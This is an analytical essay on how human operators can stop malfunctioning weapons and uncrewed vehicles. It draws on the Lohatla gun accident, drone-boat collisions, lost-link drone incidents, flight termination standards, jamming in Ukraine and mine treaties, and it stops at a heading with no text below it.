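None of the three fits the gun's rate of fire. One barrel firing 550 rounds a minute needs roughly one and a half to two seconds for 15 to 20 shots, and a little under a second for eight. Somebody may have paired the numbers the wrong way round. The much-repeated eighth of a second is long enough for only one or two shots. The burst therefore probably lasted between one and two seconds.

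A person waiting for a signal with a finger on a button takes about a quarter of a second to press it. Someone who isn't expecting trouble has to see that the gun is turning, realise that it shouldn't be, and reach a switch, which usually takes more than a second. A shell from this gun reaches the next gun, 20 metres away, in less than two hundredths of a second, so nobody could have saved the people hit by the first shot once it was fired. The only earlier warning was the gun's swing, and no public account gives its duration. If the burst did last two seconds, a very alert soldier with a hand on a cut-off switch might have shortened it, but noticing the problem would have used up nearly all of the intervention time budget.

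### The broken part

Within days, people suspected the software. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. His company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s, and during firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers had put up steel poles with a rope between them to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa, which was under an arms embargo, had automated the guns without its help, and Young suspected that the army had cut corners in testing them.

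The investigations did not confirm what he said. In *Lekota*, a report on the minister's January 2008 press conference, Semono (2008) writes that a board of inquiry under a retired general traced the accident to a broken connection in gun number 124, between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways. Engelbrecht reports that the police also found a mechanical error, and that both investigations ruled out negligence and a software glitch. The month before the press conference, after a police ballistics report pointed to a mechanical fault, the soldiers' union had drawn attention to the guns' age and maintenance in Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

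Pins had also failed on guns other than Gun 124. One had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had neither reported this to South Africa nor explained how to correct it. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins.

Semono gives the lever's full name as the "hand-motor actuator" selector, which suggests that it switches the traverse between a handwheel and a motor. If so, a broken connection could leave the lever at "hand" while the motor still drove the gearbox. The crew would then have been wrong about the gun's mode, much like the officer whose order released the missile at the F/A-18, except that the crew would have had no way of knowing. This is a guess, and the findings Lekota announced do not explain how a clamped barrel could swing or why the gun fired as it did.

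The full report might explain both, but the army kept it secret. The minister's spokesman thought its full release unlikely, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). It was still unpublished under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* describes her reply to an opposition MP, in which she cited the sensitivity of the incident and said that the chief of the defence force would brief the MP in person on request.

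A mechanical cause is still by far the most likely. The board and the police agreed on it, while Young was reasoning from trials a decade earlier. Lohatla is therefore a malfunction, one of the four departures from intention. The design was probably at fault too. About a fifth of the guns had the same broken pin, so the pin was either too weak or needed more maintenance than the army knew about, and the board recommended a redesign.

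### Limits that work without anyone intervening

After the inquiry cleared the software, Young made a different and more persuasive criticism. He told Engelbrecht that, according to the information he had, the gun's end-stops were not in place. End-stops are physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. On this gun, Young said, they would also have disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems. The opposition MP, Pieter Groenewald, asked about "static safety pins" that limit the firing area, which seem to be the same parts. The announced findings do not settle whether the stops were fitted.

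An end-stop works whether the gun swings because of a broken pin, a software error or a careless gunner. Nobody has to notice or diagnose anything. It would also have cost the exercise very little. With targets at 1,500 metres, stops set 10 degrees to either side would have let each gun cover a strip of ground about 530 metres wide:

*2 × 1,500 m × tan 10° ≈ 530 m*

The next gun in the line stood at 90 degrees, so the stops would have left a margin of 80 degrees.

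In electric mode the gun also has boundaries, but they are in the computer. They work only if the reading of the barrel's direction is correct and the drive responds to commands, so the fault that makes a gun swing may also disable them. In manual mode, as Lekota described it, the crew relied on the clamp.

The army could also have limited the harm by setting up the exercise differently. The guns stood in a straight line, 20 metres apart "for instructional purposes", so a barrel that turned 90 degrees pointed at all seven other crews. Earth banks between the guns could have helped, as could a rule that the other crews take cover while a repaired gun fires its first shots. Wider spacing would have helped little, because the shells carry for kilometres. Loading only a few rounds for the first shots would have shortened the burst, although even one explosive shell can kill.

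Physical limits have drawbacks outside a training range. An anti-aircraft gun in a war has to be able to turn in any direction, and stops that protect the neighbouring crew leave a gap through which an aircraft can attack. Limits also don't protect people inside them, such as the crew of the Tornado, which was flying through airspace that the Patriot battery was there to defend. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and has fuel for ten minutes can't get further than 30 kilometres from its launch point, which protects people 40 kilometres away but not people 20 kilometres away. Limits can replace intervention only when somebody knows in advance where the people to be protected will be, as everybody did at Lohatla, where the other crews were standing at their guns.

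The safety officer presumably had the authority to halt the exercise, which gave him control in the legal sense, but he could not have used that authority in a second or two. The people who could have prevented the deaths were those who knew about the earlier pin failure and those who decided on the layout and the stops. The army's response was also preventive. It suspended firing with all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a ministerial answer published by People's Assembly, a site that follows South Africa's parliament. The board then called for inspections, training without live ammunition, and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

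### The drone boats

The US Navy wants small autonomous boats that move in swarms without human command, partly to hinder a possible Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. The sea drones that Ukraine has used against Russia's fleet inspired the plan, but those are mostly remote-controlled. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter David Jeans described the programme's troubles. By then the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea Technologies, which was building dozens of its Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft a month.

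On 23 June 2025, during a test at Channel Islands Harbor in California, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) adds that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command".

The collision happened a few weeks later, in another test off California, between a boat built by BlackSea and one built by its rival Saronic. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

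Jeans does not mention weapons aboard any of the boats, and the BlackSea craft is called a reconnaissance vessel, so nothing suggests that either accident involved an armed boat. The accidents are relevant because the Navy is also seeking larger autonomous vessels that can carry out strikes, and those will need reliable ways to handle the same kinds of fault.

The only public explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. An L3Harris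 executive said the company stood behind the product's safety. Jeans does not say which company's software was running on which boat, so the pause is not evidence that L3Harris's software was to blame. In June 2026, a year after the capsizing, the AI Incident Database created an entry on it, but the entry relies on a single news report from 2025 and gives no official finding or repair.

The anonymous source's explanation is plausible. On such a boat, roughly, the onboard system runs the engine and steering, while the autonomy software decides where to go and sends commands to the onboard system. If different companies write the two programs, the combination can fail even when each works properly by itself. For example, the autonomy software might treat a boat as parked while the onboard system still accepts commands to accelerate. An operator who then selects the wrong boat on a screen could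 set it moving.

The stalled boat malfunctioned, if "glitch" means that its software departed from its specification. The towed boat may have worked exactly as specified. If it correctly carried out a command that somebody sent by mistake, the gap was in the specification, which should have made the boat ignore such commands while under tow. Nobody has said whether the boat that caused the collision had sensors that missed the obstacle or software that had no instructions for one. The reports don't suggest that anyone hijacked the boats or that their software resisted its operators.

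A crew could also prevent the towing accident physically, by closing a fuel valve or disconnecting the engine's power before attaching the line. Like an end-stop on a gun, this would work regardless of what command arrived or who sent it.

### When a halted machine is the hazard

The stalled boat had no power and was not moving, a condition many engineers would choose as a fail-safe state. Jeans does not say whether the software had stopped it as a precaution or had just failed. Either way, it became an obstacle in an area where other boats were moving fast. A boat at 30 knots covers 100 metres in about six and a half seconds, and at least some of the people running the test were busy with the stalled boat.

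A designer could choose something other than switching off the engine, but each choice fails somewhere.

| Situation | Engine off | Hold position under power | Return to the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty test area | Safe until the boat drifts out of it | Safe | Safe |
| Busy shipping channel | Drifts among other vessels | Blocks the channel | Has to cross traffic |
| Under tow | Safe | Pulls against the towing boat | May capsize the towing boat |
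| Near an enemy coast | The enemy may capture it | The enemy has time to find it | May lead the enemy to its base |

Even in an empty test area, a boat without power is safe for only a limited time, because a one-knot current carries it nearly two kilometres in an hour.

A boat that chose its own fail-safe state could handle more situations, holding position in open water and shutting down under tow. But it would need working sensors, navigation and software to do that, and one of those may be what has just failed. Switching off the engine requires much less, so a simple fail-safe state like this remains available after more kinds of fault. Operators can get some of the flexibility without the complexity by setting the default themselves before each phase of a mission, as long as they remember to change it.

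A stopped boat is less dangerous if others know it has stopped. International rules already require a ship that can't manoeuvre to show two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A drone boat could carry a light and a radio beacon on a separate battery, and the other boats in a swarm could slow down when they receive the radio signal. In a test like the one in July, the radio signal matters more than the light, because the boat that needed to change course had no crew to see a light.

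Even for a gun bolted to its mounting, "stopping" can mean stopping it from turning or stopping it from firing. If somebody at Lohatla had frozen the gun's movement just as it pointed along the line, but left the trigger circuit live, the rest of the burst would have gone along the line too. Cutting the trigger circuit would have been safe at any angle.

An armed boat likewise needs one fail-safe state for its weapon and another for its movement. Disabling the weapon is usually right, unless the boat is protecting somebody. But a drifting boat full of explosives is still dangerous with its weapon disabled, and someone has to approach it to tow it. Test ranges can destroy a stray missile with a flight termination system, but blowing up a boat in a harbour might do more harm than letting it drift. An operator with a stop command needs to know what the machine will do after receiving the command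 and who will be near it.

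## Drones that lost contact with their operators

A stop command works only if it reaches the machine. Crews fly military drones through a radio or satellite link. When that link breaks, which pilots call a lost link, the drone follows instructions loaded before take-off. Two American drones, a Reaper in 2009 and a Navy Fire Scout in 2010, lost their links and flew where nobody wanted them to go. Neither was an autonomous weapon, because a Reaper's crew chooses its targets and the Navy was testing the Fire Scout for surveillance. But the operators of an autonomous weapon would also be unable to send it a stop command if its link broke.

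### The Reaper over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009, a crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that carries missiles and bombs, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. According to United States Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a crewed Air Force aircraft then "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9" over a remote part of the north. The Reaper hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m., and nobody reported any injuries on the ground.

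Leaked Pentagon documents later added some details that the statement left out. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a New York Times report on the documents, says controllers in the United States repeatedly tried to regain control of the armed aircraft. When they failed, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram as a last resort and fired a missile at the Reaper before it could enter Tajikistan.

The published accounts don't explain why the crew lost control. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says only that a board would investigate. A drone of this type carries a lost-link profile, a stored route that should keep it in permitted airspace while the crew tries to restore contact. The profile may never have started, it may have contained a bad route, or a damaged flight computer may have been unable to follow it, and each fault would need a different repair.

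Shooting the Reaper down was practical because it was slow, alone and over empty country. It cruises at roughly 200 knots, so a jet can catch it from a long way behind, and the Air Force had an armed fighter within reach. A fighter could not stop the loitering munition that needs 60 seconds to reach its lorry. The Air Force kept control in the legal sense throughout, since it would have been responsible for an armed drone in Tajik airspace, but it had to send a second aircraft to get engineering control.

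### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter nearly 24 feet long, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to fly a pre-programmed route over nearby Webster Field, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off.

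When the Navy's helicopter drone lost contact with its operators, its lost-link programme should have flown it straight back to the airfield to land, a Navy spokesman explains in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead it flew about 23 miles (20 nautical miles) north-northwest at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted zone around the capital. The operators then switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it at Webster Field. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no conflicts with other aircraft.

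The link probably failed because of a problem on the ground and not in the helicopter's radio, since a different station could still command the helicopter. Separately, what the Navy called a software anomaly kept the helicopter from following its lost-link programme. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed, but doesn't say what the user did. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and said it had found and corrected the software fault.

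The operators had far more time than the Patriot crews. When they regained control, the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington. At 80 knots, a plausible cruising speed, it would have taken another 26 minutes to get there. The operators had enough time to try a second station, but they could do so only because the Navy had one ready.

### How a drone detects a lost link

A drone's only sign that its operator is out of reach is that no signal is arriving. The ground station therefore sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each one that arrives resets a timer on the drone. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the drone switches to its lost-link instructions.

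Choosing the timeout means balancing false alarms against delay. Suppose the station sends ten heartbeats a second and the drone misses one in ten at random. With a timeout of half a second, five misses in a row set off a false alarm. The number of such runs in an hour, each starting after a heartbeat that did arrive, is about:

*36,000 heartbeats × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.3*

Suppose a drone expects ten messages a second from its operator, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost. If the drone abandons its mission after half a second without a message, five misses in a row are enough, and this would happen by chance about once every three hours. A timeout of one second requires ten misses in a row, which would happen about once in 35 years of continuous flying. At 50 metres per second, the drone travels only 25 metres further during the extra half-second. Real losses come in bursts, however.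 A banking aircraft's wing can block its antenna for several seconds, so the timeout usually has to be longer than random losses would require.

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets rules for timers of this kind. The council represents the American military test ranges, and the standard covers equipment for ending the flight of missiles and drones that go astray there. Designers must base the timeout on how the vehicle performs. If two receivers each have a timer, designers can connect them so that each blocks the other from ending the flight while it still receives the signal from the ground. This prevents one broken receiver from destroying a healthy aircraft. A receiver that wrongly reports a good link could disable the timeout on both, but the standard doesn't allow this arrangement to block a termination command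 sent by a person.

### What the drone does next

A typical lost-link programme makes the drone climb, fly to a chosen point and circle there while the crew tries to reconnect. If the link stays down, the drone flies home and lands, or crashes somewhere empty before its fuel runs out. The drone can do this without a link, but it needs working navigation, engine, electrical power and flight controls, which the fault that cut the link may also have damaged. In June 2015, a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, crashed after a fuel leak started a fire, according to the Air Force's Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board. The fire damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls, so the aircraft could not fly its lost-link route.

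In February 2009 an electrical failure cut all communications with a Predator near Balad, in Iraq. It shut off its engine and carried out a pre-programmed crash that hurt nobody, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). In another release with the same title, Air Combat Command reported that a Predator supporting the war in Afghanistan lost contact that May, did not return to its base and was never found. The Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board for a Predator that disappeared in September 2017 could not establish why its link failed or why nobody could restore it. These reports cover only flights in which the Air Force lost the aircraft. A drone that reconnects after two minutes does not get an accident board, so the reports can't show how often lost-link programmes work.

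As with the stalled drone boat, the right response depends on where the machine is, and a programme that is sensible in the air may be wrong on the ground. In September 2020 a Reaper was rolling down the runway at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait when another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes how the first aircraft lost its uplink and began an uncontrolled turn. Its lost-link procedures took over while it was still on the ground, and it left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

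Geographic limits also work without a link. The drone stores a boundary, checks its position against it, and turns back or ends its flight if it crosses the boundary. In the version RCC 319 describes, the onboard system must have two independent sources of position data, with no gap in the data longer than three seconds, and must order termination within 250 milliseconds of a violation. In the combined 3.25 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second can cover about 160 metres, and a missile at 1,000 metres per second can cover more than three kilometres. The programmed boundary has to lie at least that far inside the real one, plus the distance the wreck can travel as it falls.

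Self-destruct is a way to end the flight, and a command, a timeout or crossing a boundary can trigger it. It doesn't have to involve explosives. RCC 319 notes that for aircraft it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer fly.

| Mechanism | Needs a working link? | What else has to work | Does a person decide to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop command | Yes | Main radio and flight computer | Yes |
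| Independent termination receiver | Yes, its own | Separate battery, wiring and cut-off | Yes |
| Heartbeat timeout | No, silence triggers it | Timer | No |
| Return to base | No | Navigation, engine, flight controls | No |
| Geographic limit | No | Position data, onboard computer | No |
| Self-destruct | Only if a command triggers it | Explosive charge or engine and control cut-off | Only if a command triggers it |
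| Shooting the drone down | No | A weapon within range | Yes |

When the link is lost, shooting the drone down is the only option in the table that lets a person decide to stop it. The other mechanisms that work without a link are automatic safeguards.

### A separate receiver for the stop command

An ordinary stop command travels through the same radio and computer as every other instruction, so the fault that makes the operator want to stop the drone can also block the command. Test ranges deal with this by fitting the drone with a flight termination receiver, a second radio used only to end the flight.

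RCC 319 requires the termination system to work if any other system on the vehicle fails. The termination system has its own power source, and no single fault may disable it. The receiver must get an "arm" command before it accepts a "terminate" command, which makes an accidental termination less likely. Once the receiver accepts the "terminate" command, nobody can reverse it. A drone with an autopilot may use its ordinary control link as a backup, but that link must not be able to override the independent receiver.

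The signal must also arrive at 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable reception, or about 16 times the power, across 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the end of controlled flight. Under the standard, users should add the time taken by tracking, displays, transmission and the safety officer's reaction. This total is equivalent to the intervention time budget.

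The range's safety staff also control the termination system, and the team testing the drone may not activate it without their approval. The safety officer has the authority and the means to end the flight, and doesn't depend on the test succeeding. A commander in combat usually wants the attack to succeed, so they have less reason to stop it when the evidence is ambiguous.

A battlefield also lacks most of the conditions that make the system dependable. A range can place its transmitters for good coverage, coordinate the frequencies and clear people from the ground below. The Reaper over Afghanistan was thousands of kilometres from the controllers trying to reach it.

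### How to show that a stop system is reliable

RCC 319 requires a termination system to have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Reliability is the probability that the system works when needed. The confidence level means that a system that falls short of 0.999 would pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time.

Showing this by trials alone takes a lot of them. If the true reliability is exactly 0.999, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need that chance to be no greater than 5 percent:

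*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

*n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2*

So they need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,740. Thirty successes in a row show only that the reliability is at least 90.5 percent, and 300 show that it is at least 99 percent.

Crashing 2,995 drones to test their stop commands is impractical. RCC 319 instead requires a "statistically predicted" reliability, which a builder can meet by complying with the rest of the standard, including its rules for design, component testing and checks before flight. The component tests are severe. Samples of electronic parts, for example, must survive at least 24 temperature cycles, typically between about −34°C and 71°C. This is a reasonable way to build a dependable machine, but the 0.999 reliability figure is an engineering judgment, not an observed success rate.

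Redundancy makes the target easier to reach on paper. Two independent systems that each work 97 percent of the time will both fail only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time, which gives a combined reliability of 99.91 percent. But suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a fire:

*probability that both fail = 0.003 + 0.027² ≈ 0.0037*

The pair's reliability drops to 99.6 percent, below the target. The standard therefore calls for keeping the two systems as far apart as possible, with separate batteries, cables and connectors.

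Even if receivers really do work 99.9 percent of the time, that may not be enough. If a commander has to stop a swarm of 100 drones and each receiver works independently with that reliability, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one drone won't stop. The figure also doesn't include operator failures. The operator of six munitions missed the 60-second limit about 16 percent of the time, so the overall success rate would be about 84 percent. A faster way to notice the problem would therefore help much more than a better receiver.

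### Keeping other people from sending the command

The easier it is to stop a weapon, the more useful the stop command is to the enemy. An enemy who can imitate the command can use it to disable the weapon. An enemy can also jam the channel with noise so that the real command doesn't get through.

On 29 March 1999 the Air Force accidentally showed that an imitated termination signal can work. A Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, was flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it received a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The journalist Guy Norris reported that the signal came from a test more than 250 kilometres away. The drone could not distinguish the Nellis team's signal from its own team's. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how it rolled onto its back, shut off its engine and erased its classified data before it hit the desert. The crash destroyed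 the $45 million aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

The Global Hawk carried out a valid command from people who were not its operators. The two bases were in separate areas, and the rules required bases to coordinate frequencies only within the same area. That may be adequate for low-flying aircraft, but aircraft at higher altitudes can receive radio signals from farther away. The maximum distance is about 130 kilometres at an altitude of 1,000 metres and about 500 kilometres at 15,000 metres.

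The accident helped persuade the ranges to protect the command itself. In *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results*, Tow and Arce (2008) explain that the older standard system used three audio tones in a simple sequence. Its replacement sends an encrypted digital message that identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle. The message also carries a counter, so if an enemy records a genuine command and replays it later, the receiver can recognise the old number and reject it. In October 2007 testers used the new system to end the flight of a live air-to-air missile. The 2025 edition of RCC 319 covers the digital receivers but still permits tone-based ones.

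Authentication checks that a command comes from somebody entitled to send it, but a receiver with the wrong key will reject a genuine stop command. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked an identification code because nobody had loaded it, and the same could happen with the key to a stop command. Tow and Arce also describe the burden of the locked storage, special training and extra approvals that encrypted equipment requires. This burden is tolerable on a test range, but an army that launches thousands of cheap drones a day would have to give each one a key and make sure that nobody could use a captured drone to get the other drones' keys.

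Encryption does not prevent jamming, which stops the message from arriving in readable form. The effect of jamming depends on what the drone is programmed to do when it loses contact. If the drone crashes, the jammer has destroyed it, and if it flies home, the jammer has protected the target. If it continues its attack, the jammer gains nothing, but the drone's operators can no longer call it off.

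### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio and satellite signals on a large scale, and both have been building drones that can operate without them. The drones described as "autonomous" in reports from the war use several technologies, which affect an operator's ability to abort an attack in different ways.

Some of the technology only replaces satellite navigation. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. A drone like this is not an autonomous weapon if people chose its destination before launch, but it may have no link for recalling it. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* describes two zones of jamming over Kyiv that block drones guided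 by satellite or radio but not autonomous ones. Navigation by pictures could also make some safeguards more reliable, since a drone that can determine its position without satellites can still stay within a boundary or fly home.

Terminal guidance takes over from the operator at the end of an attack. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report from June, says that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can complete their mission after Russian jamming cuts off the operator. If a person picked the target, such a drone is more like a homing missile than an autonomous weapon. But the operator loses the power to abort just as the drone gets close enough for its camera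 to show clearly what it is about to hit.

In July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, turned up with no antenna for operator control. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying it carried only a camera and a computer. "This is where everything is heading," he added, predicting that navigation, target selection and attack would all become autonomous. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have stopped this drone by radio. It doesn't prove the drone chose its own target, because a camera and a computer could also have guided it to a place somebody had picked. The V2U is a stronger candidate for a drone that chooses its own targets, since it can reportedly search for them itself.

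Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and several of the reports come from Beskrestnov alone. These sources have examined the wreckage, but they also have reasons to stress how advanced the threat is. Valle is more cautious and doubts that armies want full autonomy even where it is technically possible. The two views are compatible if most drones still have pilots while a growing minority need none for part or all of the flight. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Stopping the development is no longer possible", 2026) likewise describes growing use of AI guidance, and it discusses dummy targets as a defence. Dummies may become more attractive as jamming becomes less effective, because a drone without a link has no operator who might recognise them.

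Fibre-optic drones can resist jamming without autonomy. Each unrolls a thin glass cable behind it and exchanges video and commands through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The operator can steer the drone away from its target until the last moment, unless the cable snaps or catches on something. However, the cable's length limits the drone's range, and its weight reduces how much else the drone can carry. Fibre therefore suits short attacks near the front much better than flights of hundreds of kilometres.

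### A duty to keep the power to abort

If a state accepted a duty to be able to abort every attack until impact, then where the enemy was jamming it could control its drones by cable, program them to break off when they lost contact, or not attack with drones. If the drones broke off, the enemy could easily stop an attack by jamming the link. Both sides adopted terminal guidance to prevent this, so neither is likely to accept such a duty for strikes on tanks and guns at the front.

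A weaker duty would be to keep the power to abort for as long as a link is available. Operators can meet it with a drone that has terminal guidance, but not with the Molniya without an antenna. If jamming cuts the link 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 25 metres per second can't be recalled for the last 20 seconds. A drone without any receiver, attacking from 30 kilometres away at the same speed, can't be recalled for 20 minutes. A parked tank will probably still be a legitimate target after 20 seconds, but in 20 minutes its crew can surrender or an ambulance can stop beside it.

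Even the weaker duty has drawbacks, because an operator who transmits may reveal their position, and a receiver adds weight and expense. A drone could listen without transmitting, and the operator would transmit only to stop it. But the operator would then get no pictures from the drone, and would need to learn from a scout or another aircraft that something was wrong.

When no signal can get through, people can limit the attack only before launch. They can restrict the drone to a small area, a short flight and a narrow type of target, and they can fit a timer that disarms it, as some mines have. These limits have to be tighter in more unpredictable places. A drone searching for warships on an empty stretch of sea may be acceptable within such limits, but one searching just as freely for lorries on a road that civilians use would be very hard to defend.

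## The law of war: mines that must turn harmless and attacks that must be called off

Governments made rules for weapons that nobody can call back long before drones existed. A mine explodes when a ship, a vehicle or a person sets it off, by which time the people who laid it may be far away. The treaties on mines therefore mostly require the mine to become harmless by itself. A separate rule, covering attacks with any weapon, requires people to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule makes a stop command compulsory. All these rules belong to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions when they attack.

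### One hour for a drifting mine

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid such mines off the Chinese coast, and some broke loose and kept sinking Chinese boats after the war ended. In 1907, Hague Convention VIII forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. It also required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed their target.

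The crew that dropped such a mine could watch it, warn other ships or sink it with gunfire, but they could neither steer it nor switch it off, so "control" can't have had its engineering sense here. The French text has *contrôle*, which often means supervision. The hour therefore started roughly when nobody was watching over the mine any longer. In a two-knot current the mine would drift about 3.7 kilometres before it became harmless, so the time limit also limited how far it could travel. A loitering munition flying at 50 metres per second covers that distance in 74 seconds, and would need a much shorter timer to keep it within the same range.

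The convention was less strict about anchored mines. States promised to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time and, if they stopped watching them, to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. States whose mines did not yet meet the technical rules had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applied only if every state in the war had joined it. According to the historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, and it doesn't cover modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as law.

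### Ten thousand land mines

Ninety years later, states agreed on numerical standards for making mines harmless. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) covers mines on land and is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place. It distinguishes between self-destruction, which destroys the mine; self-neutralisation, which only makes it inoperable; and self-deactivation, in which an essential component, such as the battery, runs out.

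When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivating backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. For 10,000 mines:

*not self-destructed after 30 days ≤ 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000*

*still working after 120 days ≤ 10,000 × 0.001 = 10*

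If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, a 99 percent success rate on mines that already have one fault. A battery suits this task because it runs down whether or not the rest of the mine works. American test ranges allow the same failure rate for the systems that end a drone's flight, but those systems must act almost at once, while a mine has four months to become harmless.

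The figures are less reassuring for the people who live nearby. On day 120 as many as 1,000 mines may still lie in the ground, and because nobody can tell by looking which ten are live, a clearance team has to treat them all as dangerous. All 10,000 may also be live for most of the first month, and they will not turn off early if villagers come home on the third day.

The protocol sets different conditions for other mines.

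| Mine | What the protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, scattered from a distance | Self-destruction and a self-deactivating backup |
| Anti-personnel, placed by hand | The same, or a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor and later clear |
| Directional anti-personnel, placed right beside the unit that uses it | For up to 72 hours, soldiers who keep civilians away, without a marked and fenced area |
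| Anti-vehicle, scattered from a distance | Where feasible, self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup |

For mines placed by hand, an army can thus choose between a mechanism in the mine and guards around it. Neither option requires the army to be able to switch a mine off on command. If the enemy captures a guarded minefield, the army that laid it is excused from guarding it until it regains the area. Those mines may have no timer, so once the guards have gone, nothing limits them unless the new occupier takes over the fences, as the protocol requires where feasible. A stop command has the same weakness if the weapon has no automatic safeguard, because the enemy can jam the link.

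This law accepts self-neutralisation in place of human intervention, but most states soon decided that this was not enough for mines set off by people, and they banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects a single target object and can both destroy and deactivate itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, draws on the history of mines in arguing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which gives its legal position as of December 2025, calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

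Smith uses these newer cluster munitions to show that automatic limits can be hard to tell from automatic attacks. If a pilot drops one on a column of vehicles, you could say that she attacked the column and the sensors acted as a safeguard, keeping the submunitions from hitting part of it. You could equally say that she launched several small weapons that picked their own targets, since the same vehicles are hit either way.

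### The duty to call off an attack

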